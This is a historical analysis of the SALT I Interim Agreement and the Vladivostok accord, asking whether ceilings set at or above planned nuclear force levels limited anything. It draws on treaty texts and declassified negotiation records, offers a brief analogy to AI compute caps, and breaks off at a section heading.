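# Nuclear arms ceilings set at or above planned force levels: SALT I, Vladivostok and the lessons for AI limits

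## What SALT counted and how to tell whether a ceiling limits anything

In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), held from 1969 to 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on long-range nuclear weapons. In 1972 they froze their missile launchers at the numbers each had built or was building. In 1974, at Vladivostok, they agreed on equal ceilings of 2,400 missiles and bombers each, including up to 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads. Critics charged that ceilings this high approved a buildup instead of limiting one. Defenders answered that the buildup would have been larger without them. The same dispute can arise over any cap set at or above what people already plan to do, including a cap on the computing power developers may use to train AI models.

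### The weapons and the units

SALT dealt with weapons that could cross from one country to the other: intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) and heavy bombers. The 1979 *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (text from the American Presidency Project) defines an ICBM as a land-based missile with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. For heavy bombers, the negotiators listed types instead of setting a minimum range. The list covered the American B-52 and B-1, the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev, and any later type that could do the same job.

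The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed early on about which weapons to count. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, Soviet negotiators wanted to count every weapon that could reach the other side's territory. That rule would have included American forward-based systems, the nuclear aircraft and missiles in or near Europe and Asia, and excluded Soviet missiles that could hit Western Europe but not the United States. The Americans refused, and the forward-based systems stayed outside the limits.

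The 1972 agreement counted launchers, meaning missile silos and submarine launch tubes. Bombers did not count, and neither did warheads, an omission that the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* treats as the agreement's main gap. The Vladivostok accord counted strategic delivery vehicles, meaning long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers.

SALT limited launchers, even though warheads are what destroy cities, because launchers were easier to verify. Neither government would let the other's inspectors in, so each relied on "national technical means", chiefly satellites, which could photograph a silo but not what was under a missile's nose cone. The 1979 treaty tied launchers to missiles by allowing only one missile at each ICBM launcher and banning equipment for rapid reloading, but the number of missiles was a much weaker guide to the number of warheads.

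The MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle) loosened the link between launchers and warheads by putting several warheads on one missile, each able to strike a different target. After the main rocket motors burn out, a small final stage keeps manoeuvring and releases each warhead on a different trajectory. The first squadron of Minuteman III missiles, the American ICBMs with this final stage, became operational in December 1970, according to Air Force Materiel Command. Each missile originally carried three warheads, so 500 launchers held 1,500 warheads, according to CSIS, a Washington research institute. The Air Force installed them in place of older single-warhead Minuteman missiles, so the number of silos did not change.

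A missile's throw-weight, the payload it can carry, limits how many warheads it can hold and how large they can be. The 1979 treaty defines throw-weight as the combined weight of the re-entry vehicles, the mechanism that releases them, and penetration aids such as decoys. Soviet missiles had a great deal of it. The largest, the SS-18, carried ten warheads. The Soviet Union had these missiles in 308 silos, for a total of more than 3,000 warheads, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* (2010).

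The magazine also blames arms control, arguing that because the talks pushed to limit launchers, the logical response was to put more warheads on each one. That incentive is real, but the dates fit the American case badly. The United States first flight-tested a MIRV system in 1968, a year before the talks opened, and *The Origin of MIRV* traces the idea to work done between 1960 and 1964. Limits on launchers may have made an existing programme more valuable, but they did not start it. The first Soviet ICBM with MIRVs entered service in 1975, three years after the freeze, so the magazine's explanation is at least possible in the Soviet case.

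By 1979 the negotiators had partly closed the gap. Once a type of missile had flown with two or more independently targetable warheads, every launcher of that type counted against the MIRV ceiling, however many warheads its own missile carried. Existing types of ICBM could carry no more warheads than they had already carried in tests. Each side could build one new type of ICBM, with up to ten warheads, and an SLBM could carry up to fourteen. These rules still left room for many more warheads. Dombey (1986), in *Forgoing SALT*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, projected that American warheads would rise from about 10,500 in 1986 to about 13,700 by 1996 with SALT-type limits on launchers still in force.

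### From Helsinki to Vienna

The United States proposed a freeze on strategic missiles and bombers in January 1964, without result. In July 1968 President Johnson announced that the two governments had agreed to talk. Seven weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not open until 17 November 1969, in Helsinki.

The talks soon deadlocked over what to limit. The Soviet Union came to prefer a deal on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences alone, while the United States also wanted some restraint on offensive missiles. In May 1971 the two governments broke the deadlock by agreeing to pursue a permanent ABM treaty together with a more modest agreement on offensive missiles. President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed both, together known as SALT I, in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty had no end date. The Interim Agreement, which covered offensive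 missiles, was to last five years while negotiators worked on something more complete.

Negotiations for SALT II began that November. Two years later President Ford and Brezhnev agreed on its framework at Vladivostok, with limits to run through 1985. The treaty took nearly five more years, partly because the two sides argued about weapons that didn't fit neatly into the categories. In the final text, the 1,320 ceiling covered bombers with long-range cruise missiles as well as missiles with MIRVs, and the overall ceiling was due to fall from 2,400 to 2,250 in 1981. President Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979.

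The Senate never approved SALT II. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put off the debate. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Carter and then President Reagan promised to respect the limits as long as Moscow did, and Moscow promised the same. The treaty never entered into force, so for most of their life its ceilings rested on these promises. Reagan dropped the commitment in May 1986.

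### Three baselines

Whether a ceiling limits anything depends on which force it is compared with. The existing force is what a side has when it signs. The planned force is what it intends to have by a given year under its current programme. The no-agreement force is what it would have built by that year without an agreement. An analyst can count the existing force and, once archives open, look up the planned one, but can only estimate the no-agreement force.

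Slack is the ceiling minus the force one side plans to have in a given year, with both counted in the same unit. The ceiling requires cuts to the plan only if slack is negative. Positive slack leaves room to build more than planned.

In October 1974, a month before Vladivostok, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger described a ceiling with zero slack to the National Security Council. The United States planned to have about 2,000 missiles and bombers in the 1980s. If it accepted a ceiling of 2,000, he said, "we would have to cut nothing planned out of our forces" (State Department, *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*). A briefing paper for the same meeting, now in the Ford Library, estimated that the Soviet Union probably planned to have about 2,500. If that estimate was right, an equal ceiling that required no American cuts would have required the Soviet Union to cut about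 500 missiles and bombers from its plans.

The briefing paper also shows why comparing a ceiling with the existing force can be misleading. The United States then had about 2,200 missiles and bombers, more than it planned to keep, so a ceiling of 2,000 would have looked like a cut of 200. Some of the surplus, including 200 older B-52s and about 50 older ICBMs, was there only because of the talks. The administration would have preferred to retire these weapons and save the money, but it was keeping them until it had an agreement.

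Defenders of SALT I based their case on a comparison with the forces that would have existed without an agreement. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American notes in support of the agreement, argued that the right comparison was with "the situation we would face in the absence of agreement". The notes acknowledged that the agreement interrupted the momentum of Soviet programmes but left alone what the United States was doing (MIRVs) or could do (a new missile submarine, the future Trident). A critic could have accepted all of this and still argued that the American commitments limited nothing.

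Political scientists later turned the defenders' comparison into a general measure. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, measure a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. If that cannot be estimated reliably, they allow a comparison with either the status quo at signature or a projection of the trend up to then, though they admit that both substitutes are crude.

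The no-agreement force is often larger than the planned one, because an unrestrained rival would force the planners to add more. But it can also be smaller, because plans fail, and a ceiling that cuts the plan may then change nothing. According to the 1972 notes, for example, the administration did not believe it could get its full Safeguard ABM system through Congress. Had it measured the ABM Treaty against the full Safeguard plan, it would have claimed credit for cancelling missile defences that Congress was not going to fund.

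### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a country has 1,000 launchers and has been adding 60 a year. It plans to continue at that rate for five years and stop at 1,300. Without an agreement, its rival, which is also building, would speed up, and the country would respond by adding 120 a year, reaching 1,600 over the same five years. Instead, the two sign a treaty with a ceiling of 1,300 each.

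| Baseline | Launchers | Ceiling of 1,300 minus the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Existing force | 1,000 | +300 |
| Planned force, year five | 1,300 | 0 (the slack) |
| No-agreement force, year five | 1,600 | −300 |

A critic points out that the treaty permits and legitimizes 300 more launchers, all of which the country already planned to add. A defender points out that the country will have 300 fewer launchers than it would have had without the treaty. Both claims are true, so the two can keep disagreeing even though they accept the same figures.

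Their main disagreement is over the 1,600. If the rival would not have sped up, the country would have stopped at 1,300 anyway, and the defender's argument fails. The substitutes that Downs and colleagues allow do not settle the matter. The status quo gives 1,000 and the earlier trend gives 1,300, so either would make this treaty look shallow, even though the example is set up so that it prevents 300 launchers. Both leave out the change of pace that the agreement prevented, which is the effect the defender claims.

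A ceiling on launchers could also increase the number of warheads. Suppose that without a treaty, 1,600 launchers would each have held three warheads in year five, for a total of 4,800. If the treaty doesn't change the number of warheads per launcher, 1,300 launchers hold 3,900, and the defender's point still holds when we count warheads instead of launchers. But if the military puts four warheads on each launcher to make up for having fewer launchers, the total is 5,200, and the ceiling has reduced launchers while increasing warheads. This is a stronger charge than saying that the ceiling did nothing, and it requires evidence that the military added the fourth warhead because of the treaty.

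### What the evidence can reach

The text of an agreement and a count of weapons on the day of signature are enough to calculate the gap between the ceiling and the existing force, but they don't show either side's intentions. Treaty totals also differ from military totals. Dombey notes that arms control inventories include some retired bombers that no one would fly, and assume that each missile carries the largest number of warheads it has carried in tests. Subtracting a military count from a treaty ceiling therefore gives a gap that is partly due to different counting rules. Counts from later years show what each side built under the limits, but judging the limits' effect also requires knowing what each side would have built without them.

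Planning papers are the best evidence of the planned force, and historians now have many from the American side. But plans are easier to change than silos already built. When Kissinger gave his figure of 2,000, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger replied that the country could easily keep 250 B-52s as well, which would change the American slack by 250. Budgets are firmer evidence because they show what Congress paid for, but they cover only the next few years. Testimony at hearings can show that an official cited the treaty when asking for a weapon. To judge whether Congress would have bought it anyway, historians again have to estimate what force the country would have built without an agreement.

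Western analysts long had little but intelligence estimates of Soviet plans, and some of those estimates were wrong. In the 1960s American estimators failed to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*. Estimates written after the agreements of May 1972 also can't show what the Soviet Union would have done without them, because those forecasts already include the agreements' effect. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack*, from October of that year, warned of "special difficulties" because the agreements had altered Moscow's choices.

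Transcripts of the bargaining can establish what the negotiators knew about the slack in a ceiling when they agreed to it, but they are weaker evidence of why they agreed. Historians with access to the American records still disagree about Washington's motives. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) reports that recent scholars have questioned the view that Washington sought stability through SALT and argue that its approach was far more competitive. Published polemics are less reliable on the facts, but they show which baseline each writer had in mind, often without the writer naming it.

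There is no direct evidence for the no-agreement force, so it can only be estimated. Dombey cites a CIA projection that the Soviet Union could have 21,000 warheads by the mid-1990s if the limits lapsed, against roughly 15,000 on her own projections if SALT-type limits continued. The difference of nearly 6,000 depends on what Soviet leaders would have chosen to do, and Dombey declined to call any of it a forecast, since future behaviour "cannot be known". The Federation of American Scientists' *Taunting Pandora* (1984) argued for keeping the limits but conceded that without them American planners had to work from Soviet production capacity, a method prone to overestimation. For the American force without SALT, it mainly used the Reagan administration's existing programme. That programme is the planned force, so a comparison with it measures slack.

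## The 1972 treaty text compared with the forces in place

The Interim Agreement consists of eight short articles and a Protocol on submarines. The two delegations also initialled agreed statements about what the articles meant, and each recorded some statements that the other had not accepted. A government narrative printed with the text in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* calls the agreement "essentially a holding action".

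### What the articles prohibited

In Article I the two governments promised not to start building any more fixed, land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. The text, which FAS's *Interim Agreement* (1972) reproduces with the accompanying statements, gives no number for ICBMs. The totals usually quoted come from the American side. In its letter submitting the agreement to Nixon, the Department of State (1972) counted 1,054 American launchers, all operational, and estimated that the Soviet Union had "about 1,618", including those under construction. A freeze can work without an agreed count. American analysts could catch a violation by spotting a new silo, without knowing exactly how many old ones there were.

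The July date left five weeks after the signing in which either side could have started building more silos. The delegations closed this gap by agreeing to observe the limits from the day of signature.

Article II dealt with heavy missiles, above all the Soviet SS-9, then the largest in service. Neither side could convert launchers for light ICBMs, or for older types deployed before 1964, into launchers for modern heavy ones. Since Article I already banned new silos, the Soviet Union could have no more heavy launchers than it had built or was building. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put that number at 313 in Senate testimony in March 1973. Seik (1973), a NATO staff chairman, circulated extracts from the testimony in *Published Material Related to Nuclear Defence*. The United States had no modern heavy ICBMs, and under these two articles it could not acquire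 any.

The agreement does not define "heavy", however. The Americans wanted a common definition and the Soviets would not agree to one, so the Americans recorded their own, which covered any ICBM significantly larger in volume than the largest light missile then in service, the Soviet SS-11. The Soviets did agree that neither side would enlarge its silos by more than 10 to 15 percent when modernizing. "You cannot put large missiles into small holes," Brezhnev said "very irritably" on 23 May 1972, according to the transcript quoted in *SALT and the Classic Era of Arms Control* (Aftergood, 2010). But a silo 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper has about 52 percent more volume (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 ≈ 1.52), and nothing in the agreed statements rules out enlarging both dimensions. The Soviet Union could therefore put a considerably bigger missile in an SS-11 silo and violate only the American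 definition, which it had never accepted.

Article III limited submarine launchers and modern missile submarines to the numbers operational and under construction on the day of signature, plus any that replaced older launchers. Article IV allowed both sides to modernize and replace their missiles and launchers within these limits. Each side would check the other's compliance by satellite and similar means, and neither would interfere with those checks or use deliberate concealment to impede them. A Standing Consultative Commission would handle disputes. Either side could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that its supreme interests were in jeopardy.

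The two governments also agreed in Article VII to keep negotiating, and some supporters relied heavily on that promise to defend the agreement. One witness in 1972 described their arguments as "basically promissory", in that they presented the agreement, whatever its defects, as a first step towards better ones (testimony reprinted in National Institute for Public Policy, 2022).

### The Protocol and the replacement rule

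The two sides wrote down numbers for submarines, though not for ICBMs. The Protocol gives the United States a baseline of 656 SLBM launchers and a maximum of 710, on no more than 44 modern submarines. It gives the Soviet Union a baseline of 740 launchers and a maximum of 950, on no more than 62 modern submarines. Every launcher above the baseline had to replace either a pre-1964 type of ICBM launcher or a launcher on an older submarine.

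Trading an old ICBM launcher for a new submarine launcher leaves the total unchanged. To reach 950 submarine launchers, the Soviet Union had to add 210 and give up 210 of its older SS-7 and SS-8 ICBM launchers. The United States could make the same trade with its 54 Titan II launchers.

| | ICBM launchers | SLBM launchers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, baseline | 1,618 | 740 | 2,358 |
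| Soviet Union, after full replacement | 1,408 | 950 | 2,358 |
| United States, baseline | 1,054 | 656 | 1,710 |
| United States, after full replacement | 1,000 | 710 | 1,710 |

Some sources give different figures. Moorer counted 209 older Soviet ICBMs, not 210, so his Soviet total was 2,359, one more than the exchange rule would produce. The Pentagon's OSD Historical Office gives the American submarine limit as 744 launchers, which contradicts the Protocol.

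The right to exchange was worth much more to the Soviet Union than to the United States. Moorer expected the first of the new American Trident submarines in late 1978, a year after the agreement was due to expire. Until then the United States had no submarines to put the extra 54 launchers in. The Soviet Union was already building submarines, and Moorer thought it would probably use the right.

The Soviets also did not have to start dismantling anything until the submarine carrying their 741st launcher began its sea trials. The missiles they would then give up were less useful than the ones they gained. American officials considered the SS-7s and SS-8s "soft", meaning that a nearby explosion could easily destroy them on the ground, whereas a missile on a submarine at sea is hard to find. The Soviet force could therefore become much better at surviving an attack even with the total fixed at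 2,358.

### Launchers under construction

The United States had no ICBM launchers under construction on the day of signature, so the freeze limited the American ICBM force to its existing size. The Soviet Union was in the middle of a buildup, and one of the agreed statements allowed it to complete any launcher "under active construction". According to Moorer, it had 1,527 operational ICBM launchers in mid-1972, with about 60 small silos and 31 large ones still to finish. Completing them would bring the total to 1,618, an increase of 6 percent.

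Excavation makes it fairly clear when a silo is under construction, but the two sides disagreed about when a submarine was. The Americans estimated that the Soviet Union had launched 30 modern missile submarines by mid-1972 and had another 12 in its assembly buildings, for a total of 42. The Soviets maintained that the total was 48, because other yards and workshops were already making major sections of more boats.

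Moorer's figures, as Seik reprinted them, allow a rough estimate of how many launchers those six submarines represented. Of the 30 submarines already launched, 29 had 16 launchers each and one had 12, for a total of 476. Older nuclear-powered submarines carried another 30, bringing the number afloat to 506. If the boats still under construction were to carry 12 to 16 launchers each, the American count of 42 submarines implies a baseline of 650 to 698 launchers, and the Soviet count of 48 implies 722 to 794. The two sides settled on a Protocol baseline of 740 by bargaining. That is within the Soviet range and exceeds the American one by at least 42. Under it, the Soviet Union could add 234 launchers to those it had afloat without scrapping any old missiles.

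The rule also made the ceiling depend on when the two governments signed. *NSSM-28 Report* (Smith, 1969), an interagency study for the coming talks, put the Soviet ICBM force in mid-1969 at 1,046 to 1,056 launchers, with another 228 to 290 under construction. The same rule would then have limited the Soviet Union to between 1,274 and 1,346. By May 1972 that total had reached 1,618. The Soviet Union raised its own ceiling with every silo it started during the talks, while the United States had stopped building and gained nothing from the delay.

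The negotiators could stop work in progress when they wanted to. The ABM Treaty required the United States to abandon a missile-defence site it had begun building near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, but the Interim Agreement did not require either side to abandon any silos or submarines.

### Why the negotiators counted launchers

According to Smith, the Johnson administration told Moscow in 1967 and 1968, well before the talks opened, that it had in mind a "leveling off" of missile launchers, "not an outright freeze or a reduction". It also said the agreement would apply to launchers instead of missiles to make it easier to verify. So the idea of letting the numbers rise a little further before they stopped came from the Americans, several years before 1972.

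The case for limiting launchers rather than missiles rested on what satellites could photograph. The American CORONA satellites of the 1960s photographed buildings, submarines and aircraft but captured few technical details, according to The Space Review. Missile silos are large, fixed and slow to build, while the missiles themselves are much harder to count. In *The START Proposal*, a report for Congress, Lowenthal (1982) explained that analysts could observe raw materials arriving at a factory or workers changing shifts, but could not tell what the factory had made unless they saw it leave.

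Another advantage of launchers was that a government could destroy them visibly. Lowenthal describes the general procedure, although the details were secret. To eliminate a silo, a crew would strip out the cables and power connections, blow the silo up and fill the crater with dirt. For a submarine, the crew could cut out the section with the launch tubes and weld the rest of the hull back together.

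The Interim Agreement counted the 550 Minuteman III silos as 550 launchers, however many warheads their missiles carried. According to Lowenthal, the United States had tested the missile with seven warheads but deployed it with three. The silos therefore held 1,650 warheads by the American account, but an outsider who assumed the largest number tested would have counted 3,850.

Even launchers were only partly visible. The Soviets assembled submarines indoors, so satellites could not photograph some of the boats counted as "under construction". This helps explain how the two sides' counts could differ by six. During the negotiations the American delegation stressed that the ban on deliberate concealment had to apply to places where submarines were fitting out or berthed. But Article V also states that neither side had to change its current construction practices, so the Soviets could keep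 assembling submarines indoors.

### What the agreement left free

The agreement did not limit MIRVs. According to the *Special SALT Briefing Notes*, American notes from May 1972 in the National Security Archive, each side had proposed a ban that the other rejected. The Americans wanted to prohibit testing and deployment, which they could monitor. The Soviets wanted to prohibit production and deployment but refused the on-site inspections needed to check production.

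The result suited the programmes the United States already had. The Department of State assured Nixon that the Air Force could keep converting silos for the Minuteman III and the Navy could keep converting submarines for the Poseidon, its first missile with MIRVs. According to the briefing notes, the Minuteman conversions alone would raise that force from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100. If the Soviets deployed MIRVs extensively, the Americans could add nearly 1,000 more warheads by converting the remaining Minutemen, and another 1,500 to 2,000 on submarines by accepting a shorter range.

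The Soviet Union had similar freedom and larger missiles. Moorer told the Senate that the agreement allowed the Soviets to replace the SS-9 with about 300 heavy missiles carrying MIRVs, and that their advantage in throw-weight would let them considerably narrow the American lead in warheads without exceeding any limit. He saw no significant constraint on the quality of the missiles except the rule on silo size.

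The agreement did not limit bombers or cruise missiles either. The Americans had about 450 B-52s against about 190 Soviet heavy bombers, according to the briefing notes. This advantage was one reason American officials could accept fewer missile launchers. The OSD Historical Office explains the unequal ceilings as compensation for the American lead in warheads, MIRV technology and accuracy, which the agreement did not limit.

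Neither side had mobile ICBMs in 1972, so the Soviets argued that there was nothing to freeze. The Americans, who expected mobile launchers to be difficult to verify, proposed banning them but withdrew the proposal to get an agreement. They stated formally that they would consider any deployment "inconsistent with the objectives" of the agreement, but this unilateral statement did not bind the Soviets. The Soviets also unilaterally claimed a right to more submarines if America's NATO allies built more, and the Americans rejected that claim twice.

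### Permission and intent

The text and the force counts together establish part of the critics' charge. Neither side had to scrap an offensive launcher when it signed. The Soviet Union could finish 91 more silos and add well over 200 submarine launchers before it had to scrap anything, and both sides could multiply their warheads. It was therefore wrong to describe the agreement as a cut in offensive forces.

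"Permitted" can mislead here, because before May 1972 no treaty limited how many launchers either government could build. The Soviet Union already had the right to build 1,618 ICBMs, and the agreement took away its right to start any more. That was a real sacrifice only if Soviet leaders had intended to build more, which the wording of Article I does not show. The American briefing notes acknowledge this uncertainty, saying "Perhaps the Soviets did not intend to go above present numbers," and adding that now they could not do so for five years without breaking the agreement.

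American estimates put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers under construction at between 228 and 290 in mid-1969, but only 91 in mid-1972. The Soviet silo programme may have been ending on its own, in which case the freeze on ICBMs stopped very little. The decline could also have been a pause between two rounds of building. Moorer reported that the Soviets were testing three new ICBMs at the time, but these could have gone into old silos or new ones, so the tests do not show which explanation is right.

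It is just as hard to infer a Soviet plan from the submarine ceiling. Moorer sketched two possible Soviet forces for the mid-1970s, one that kept the old ICBMs and stopped at 740 submarine launchers, and one that gave up those ICBMs and built up to 950. Both would have complied with the agreement. Moorer thought the second more likely, but this was a judgement about Soviet priorities that he could not have drawn from the Protocol.

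The unilateral statements come closest to showing what each side wanted, because they record what it asked for and failed to get. They show that the Soviets would not accept a common definition of a heavy missile and did not want a ban on mobile missiles. A government might refuse such limits because they would stop a weapon it is planning, or because it sees no reason to give up an option without getting something in return.

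## Transcripts of the bargaining in Moscow and Vladivostok

Declassified American records of the talks sometimes show where a number came from or why a negotiator refused a limit. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser in 1972, wrote up his own conversations with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. At larger meetings, American officials took the notes, and they could record what the Soviets said among themselves only when someone overheard it. The American side of the record also has gaps. The State Department's Office of the Historian, which publishes the documents, notes that Nixon and Kissinger made many decisions about the Soviet Union in conversation, outside the normal channels, so its editors had to rely heavily on White House tapes and telephone transcripts.

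### Who proposed 950 missiles and 62 submarines

At the start of 1972 the two governments had not yet agreed to limit submarines. In February Dobrynin complained about the planned American Trident submarine. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, he said a freeze would look like a means of stopping a Soviet programme already under way while the United States prepared its own.

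The idea of trading old missiles for new submarines came up again in March, over lunch at the Soviet embassy. Kissinger suggested that the Soviet Union could convert its G-class and H-class submarines, older boats with three missiles each, into about six modern ones. "Thinking out loud", he added that the Soviets might also exchange a few of their oldest ICBMs for submarines. Dobrynin asked what total this would allow. According to Kissinger's *Memorandum of Conversation*, published by the Office of the Historian, he did not know but promised to find out.

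On 6 April Dobrynin reported that Moscow would find it very difficult to include submarines and suggested leaving them for the next round of talks. Kissinger answered that the United States would then want a slight advantage in missile defences, according to a second Office of the Historian *Editorial Note*. Later that month Kissinger flew secretly to Moscow, where Brezhnev gave him a paper listing 950 missiles and 62 boats.

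Brezhnev made the formal proposal, but Kissinger maintained that the Americans had calculated the limit of 62 submarines. He explained the calculation to the Soviet negotiators on 25 May, during the Moscow summit. The Soviet Union had 41 to 43 modern missile submarines, finished or under construction. Converting the G and H classes would bring the total to 48, and exchanging the old ICBMs would bring it to 62. "This is how the 62 originated with us," he said, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations*. The 210 or so old ICBMs would account for the last 14 boats if each new boat had about 15 launchers.

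Brezhnev justified the number differently, arguing that the United States, Britain and France together had 50 missile submarines, so the Soviet Union was entitled to more than the Americans alone. Kissinger rejected the argument but kept the numbers. "We left it that the figures were agreed," he told Nixon in a briefing before the summit (Office of the Historian, *Paper Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*).

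Kissinger started from the launchers that the Soviet Union already had or was building and assumed that it would exchange every old one for a new one. Brezhnev compared the Soviet fleet with NATO's. Neither calculation started from a Soviet building plan, so the derivation of 62 does not show whether the ceiling was above or below what the Soviet navy intended to build.

At the summit, Brezhnev told Nixon he was "not even sure" that the Soviet Union could build up to 950 in its current Five-Year Plan, which ran to 1975, and said that it might be beyond the country's economic capacity. Taken literally, this puts the ceiling above the Soviet plan for 1975. But according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that meeting, he said it while protesting about Trident. He had just read in the *Washington Post* that the United States would build ten new submarines with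 24 missiles each, and he had reason to make 950 sound like a poor bargain.

Shortly before this, Nixon, prompted by Kissinger, had told Brezhnev that he had tentatively ordered the navy to speed up its submarine programme and had then stopped because of the talks. If this was true, the United States would have built a larger force without an agreement than the one it planned, as defenders of SALT argued. But Nixon was trying to persuade Brezhnev that both countries would pay billions more without an agreement, so his claim is weak evidence unless the budget papers support it.

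The two leaders were franker about the American ceiling. The United States had 41 submarines and would be allowed 44, but Nixon privately assured Brezhnev that he would not build the other three. Both men therefore knew that the American limit of 710 launchers was 54 more than Nixon intended to have during the agreement.

### The dispute over the baseline

With the ceilings settled in April, the hardest bargaining in May was over the baseline above which the Soviet Union had to start scrapping old missiles. On 17 May Moscow's instructions to its delegation set the baseline at 48 modern submarines, as Kissinger (1972) cabled to Gerard Smith, head of the American delegation in Helsinki. Four days later, in a *Backchannel Message* to Smith, Kissinger (1972) rejected that figure and wrote that the real number was 41 to 43. He added that "for Congressional reasons" the Soviets had to retire some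 G-class and H-class boats as they built up to 62.

The Soviets had defended 48 by pointing to submarine sections already under construction in other yards. At the summit, Brezhnev told Nixon that geography put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage and that Nixon had been fair enough to allow it seven more submarines than the American 41. That also makes 48, so the number had two unrelated justifications and looks more like a bargaining position than a count of submarines.

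The Americans derived their baseline of 740 launchers from Brezhnev's ceiling of 950 rather than from a count. Smith (1972), in a *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*, called 740 "a relatively safe arbitrary figure" and explained to Kissinger how they had arrived at it. The CIA's estimate of modern submarines implied 608 to 652 launchers, and the G and H classes had another 100, for a total of 708 to 752. The Soviet Union also had 209 old ICBM launchers, and 950 minus 209 is 741, so the Americans chose 740 from within that range to require the Soviets to give up all their old ICBMs.

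On 25 May Leonid Smirnov, a deputy chairman of the Soviet Council of Ministers, multiplied 48 submarines by 16 launchers and got 768. "The arithmetic is not hard, the politics is hard," Kissinger told him, and offered three options. The agreement could omit the current number and treat the next submarine as a replacement. It could accept 48 submarines but include the older nuclear-powered ones. Or it could accept 740 launchers, perhaps even 768, but include the 100 on the G and H classes. Under any of them, he said, "you will end up with 62 subs and 950 missiles".

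He was right about the final number of submarines. But the baseline also determined how many old launchers the Soviet Union would have to scrap to have 950 modern ones, and the two sides disagreed widely about that number.

| Baseline | Modern launchers in the baseline | Old launchers to scrap for 950 modern ones |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet position: 768, all modern | 768 | 182 |
| American position: 740, including 100 on the G and H classes | 640 | 310 |
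| Settlement: 740, including 30 on the H class | 710 | 240 |

The American position would have eliminated practically every old Soviet launcher. The two sides settled in between, partly because the Soviet draft referred to 740 launchers on "nuclear" submarines. The H-class boats were old but nuclear-powered, so Kissinger asked whether the 740 included them. Smirnov said yes, and that this had always been the Soviet position.

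That left about 70 missiles on the diesel-powered G class, which the Soviets refused to count. After the ballet Kissinger proposed counting a G-class boat's missiles only if the Soviets replaced them with modern ones. The Protocol signed the next day contains this rule. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs, quoted in the Office of the Historian's notes to the *Memorandum of Conversations*, that the Soviets in the end kept their 30 H-class missiles and stopped at 920 modern ones.

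Kissinger told the Soviets that he had no difficulty with 950 missiles and 62 submarines, but that at home he needed to be able to describe new submarines as replacements. He called the missiles they would replace "antiquated". This supports the critics' complaint that American negotiators cared more about making the ceiling presentable than about lowering it. But when Kissinger asked Washington whether to drop submarines from the agreement, the Pentagon's civilian leaders, the director of the CIA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all said no. They preferred delay to an agreement without a submarine limit or with one above 950. Their answer shows that they saw some value in the ceiling, though it does not prove that they thought the Soviets would otherwise have exceeded 950, since they expected to have to defend the agreement in the Senate.

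The negotiators disagreed about what they had already told each other. Kissinger insisted that his figure of 48 submarines had always included the older boats. "Not with me," Dobrynin replied. Smirnov cited a message from 17 March, which he took to mean that Nixon had accepted 48 modern submarines, not counting the older boats. Such misunderstandings were likely when so much of the bargaining took place between two men, each reporting to his own government.

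### From unequal limits to Vladivostok's equal ones

On 23 November 1974 Ford and Brezhnev took a train from an airfield to a sanatorium near Vladivostok. On the way, Brezhnev told Ford "off the record" that the arms talks had gone wrong. "In fact we have been spurring the arms race further and further," he said, according to the transcript in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Vladivostok Summit* (1974). The critics soon made the same charge. Brezhnev might well have wanted to sound more peaceable than Ford before they bargained, and he did not propose lower ceilings when they met that evening.

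Brezhnev had already offered the Americans a limit of 2,400 delivery vehicles each by 1985, with the United States held to 2,200 until then. The difference was to compensate for the submarines of America's allies, according to the briefing memorandum that Sonnenfeldt prepared for Kissinger to send to Ford (*Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State*). Ford wanted equality from 1984. Brezhnev suggested instead that the treaty give both sides 2,400 and that Ford promise in a letter not to build the last 200 before the end of 1985. Kissinger refused, saying the letter might not bind the next president, especially if Congress did not know about it.

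Kissinger then told Brezhnev that he would prefer unequal limits on strategic grounds. The last 200 American weapons would be ageing B-52s and Polaris submarines, which "could be used perhaps against China or God knows whom", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 23 November. Ford agreed on the substance but said Congress and the public would accept only equal totals.

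Kissinger had reason to belittle these 200 weapons in front of Brezhnev, because he wanted Brezhnev to allow them. But he had said much the same in private a month earlier, when he told the National Security Council that the United States planned to have only about 2,000 missiles and bombers. The critics have strong evidence here. Ford and Kissinger asked for an American ceiling of 2,400 to match the Soviet one, knowing that the United States would have to keep old weapons to reach it.

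Late in the evening Brezhnev left the room, and when he came back he gave up the difference of 200. He proposed 2,400 delivery vehicles and 1,320 missiles with MIRVs for each side, which either could reach at any time after 1977. "No other restrictions?" asked Kissinger. "None," said Brezhnev, though he added that neither side could build new silos. Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, later described giving up the difference as "an enormous concession", but it raised the American ceiling without lowering the Soviet one.

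### The terms

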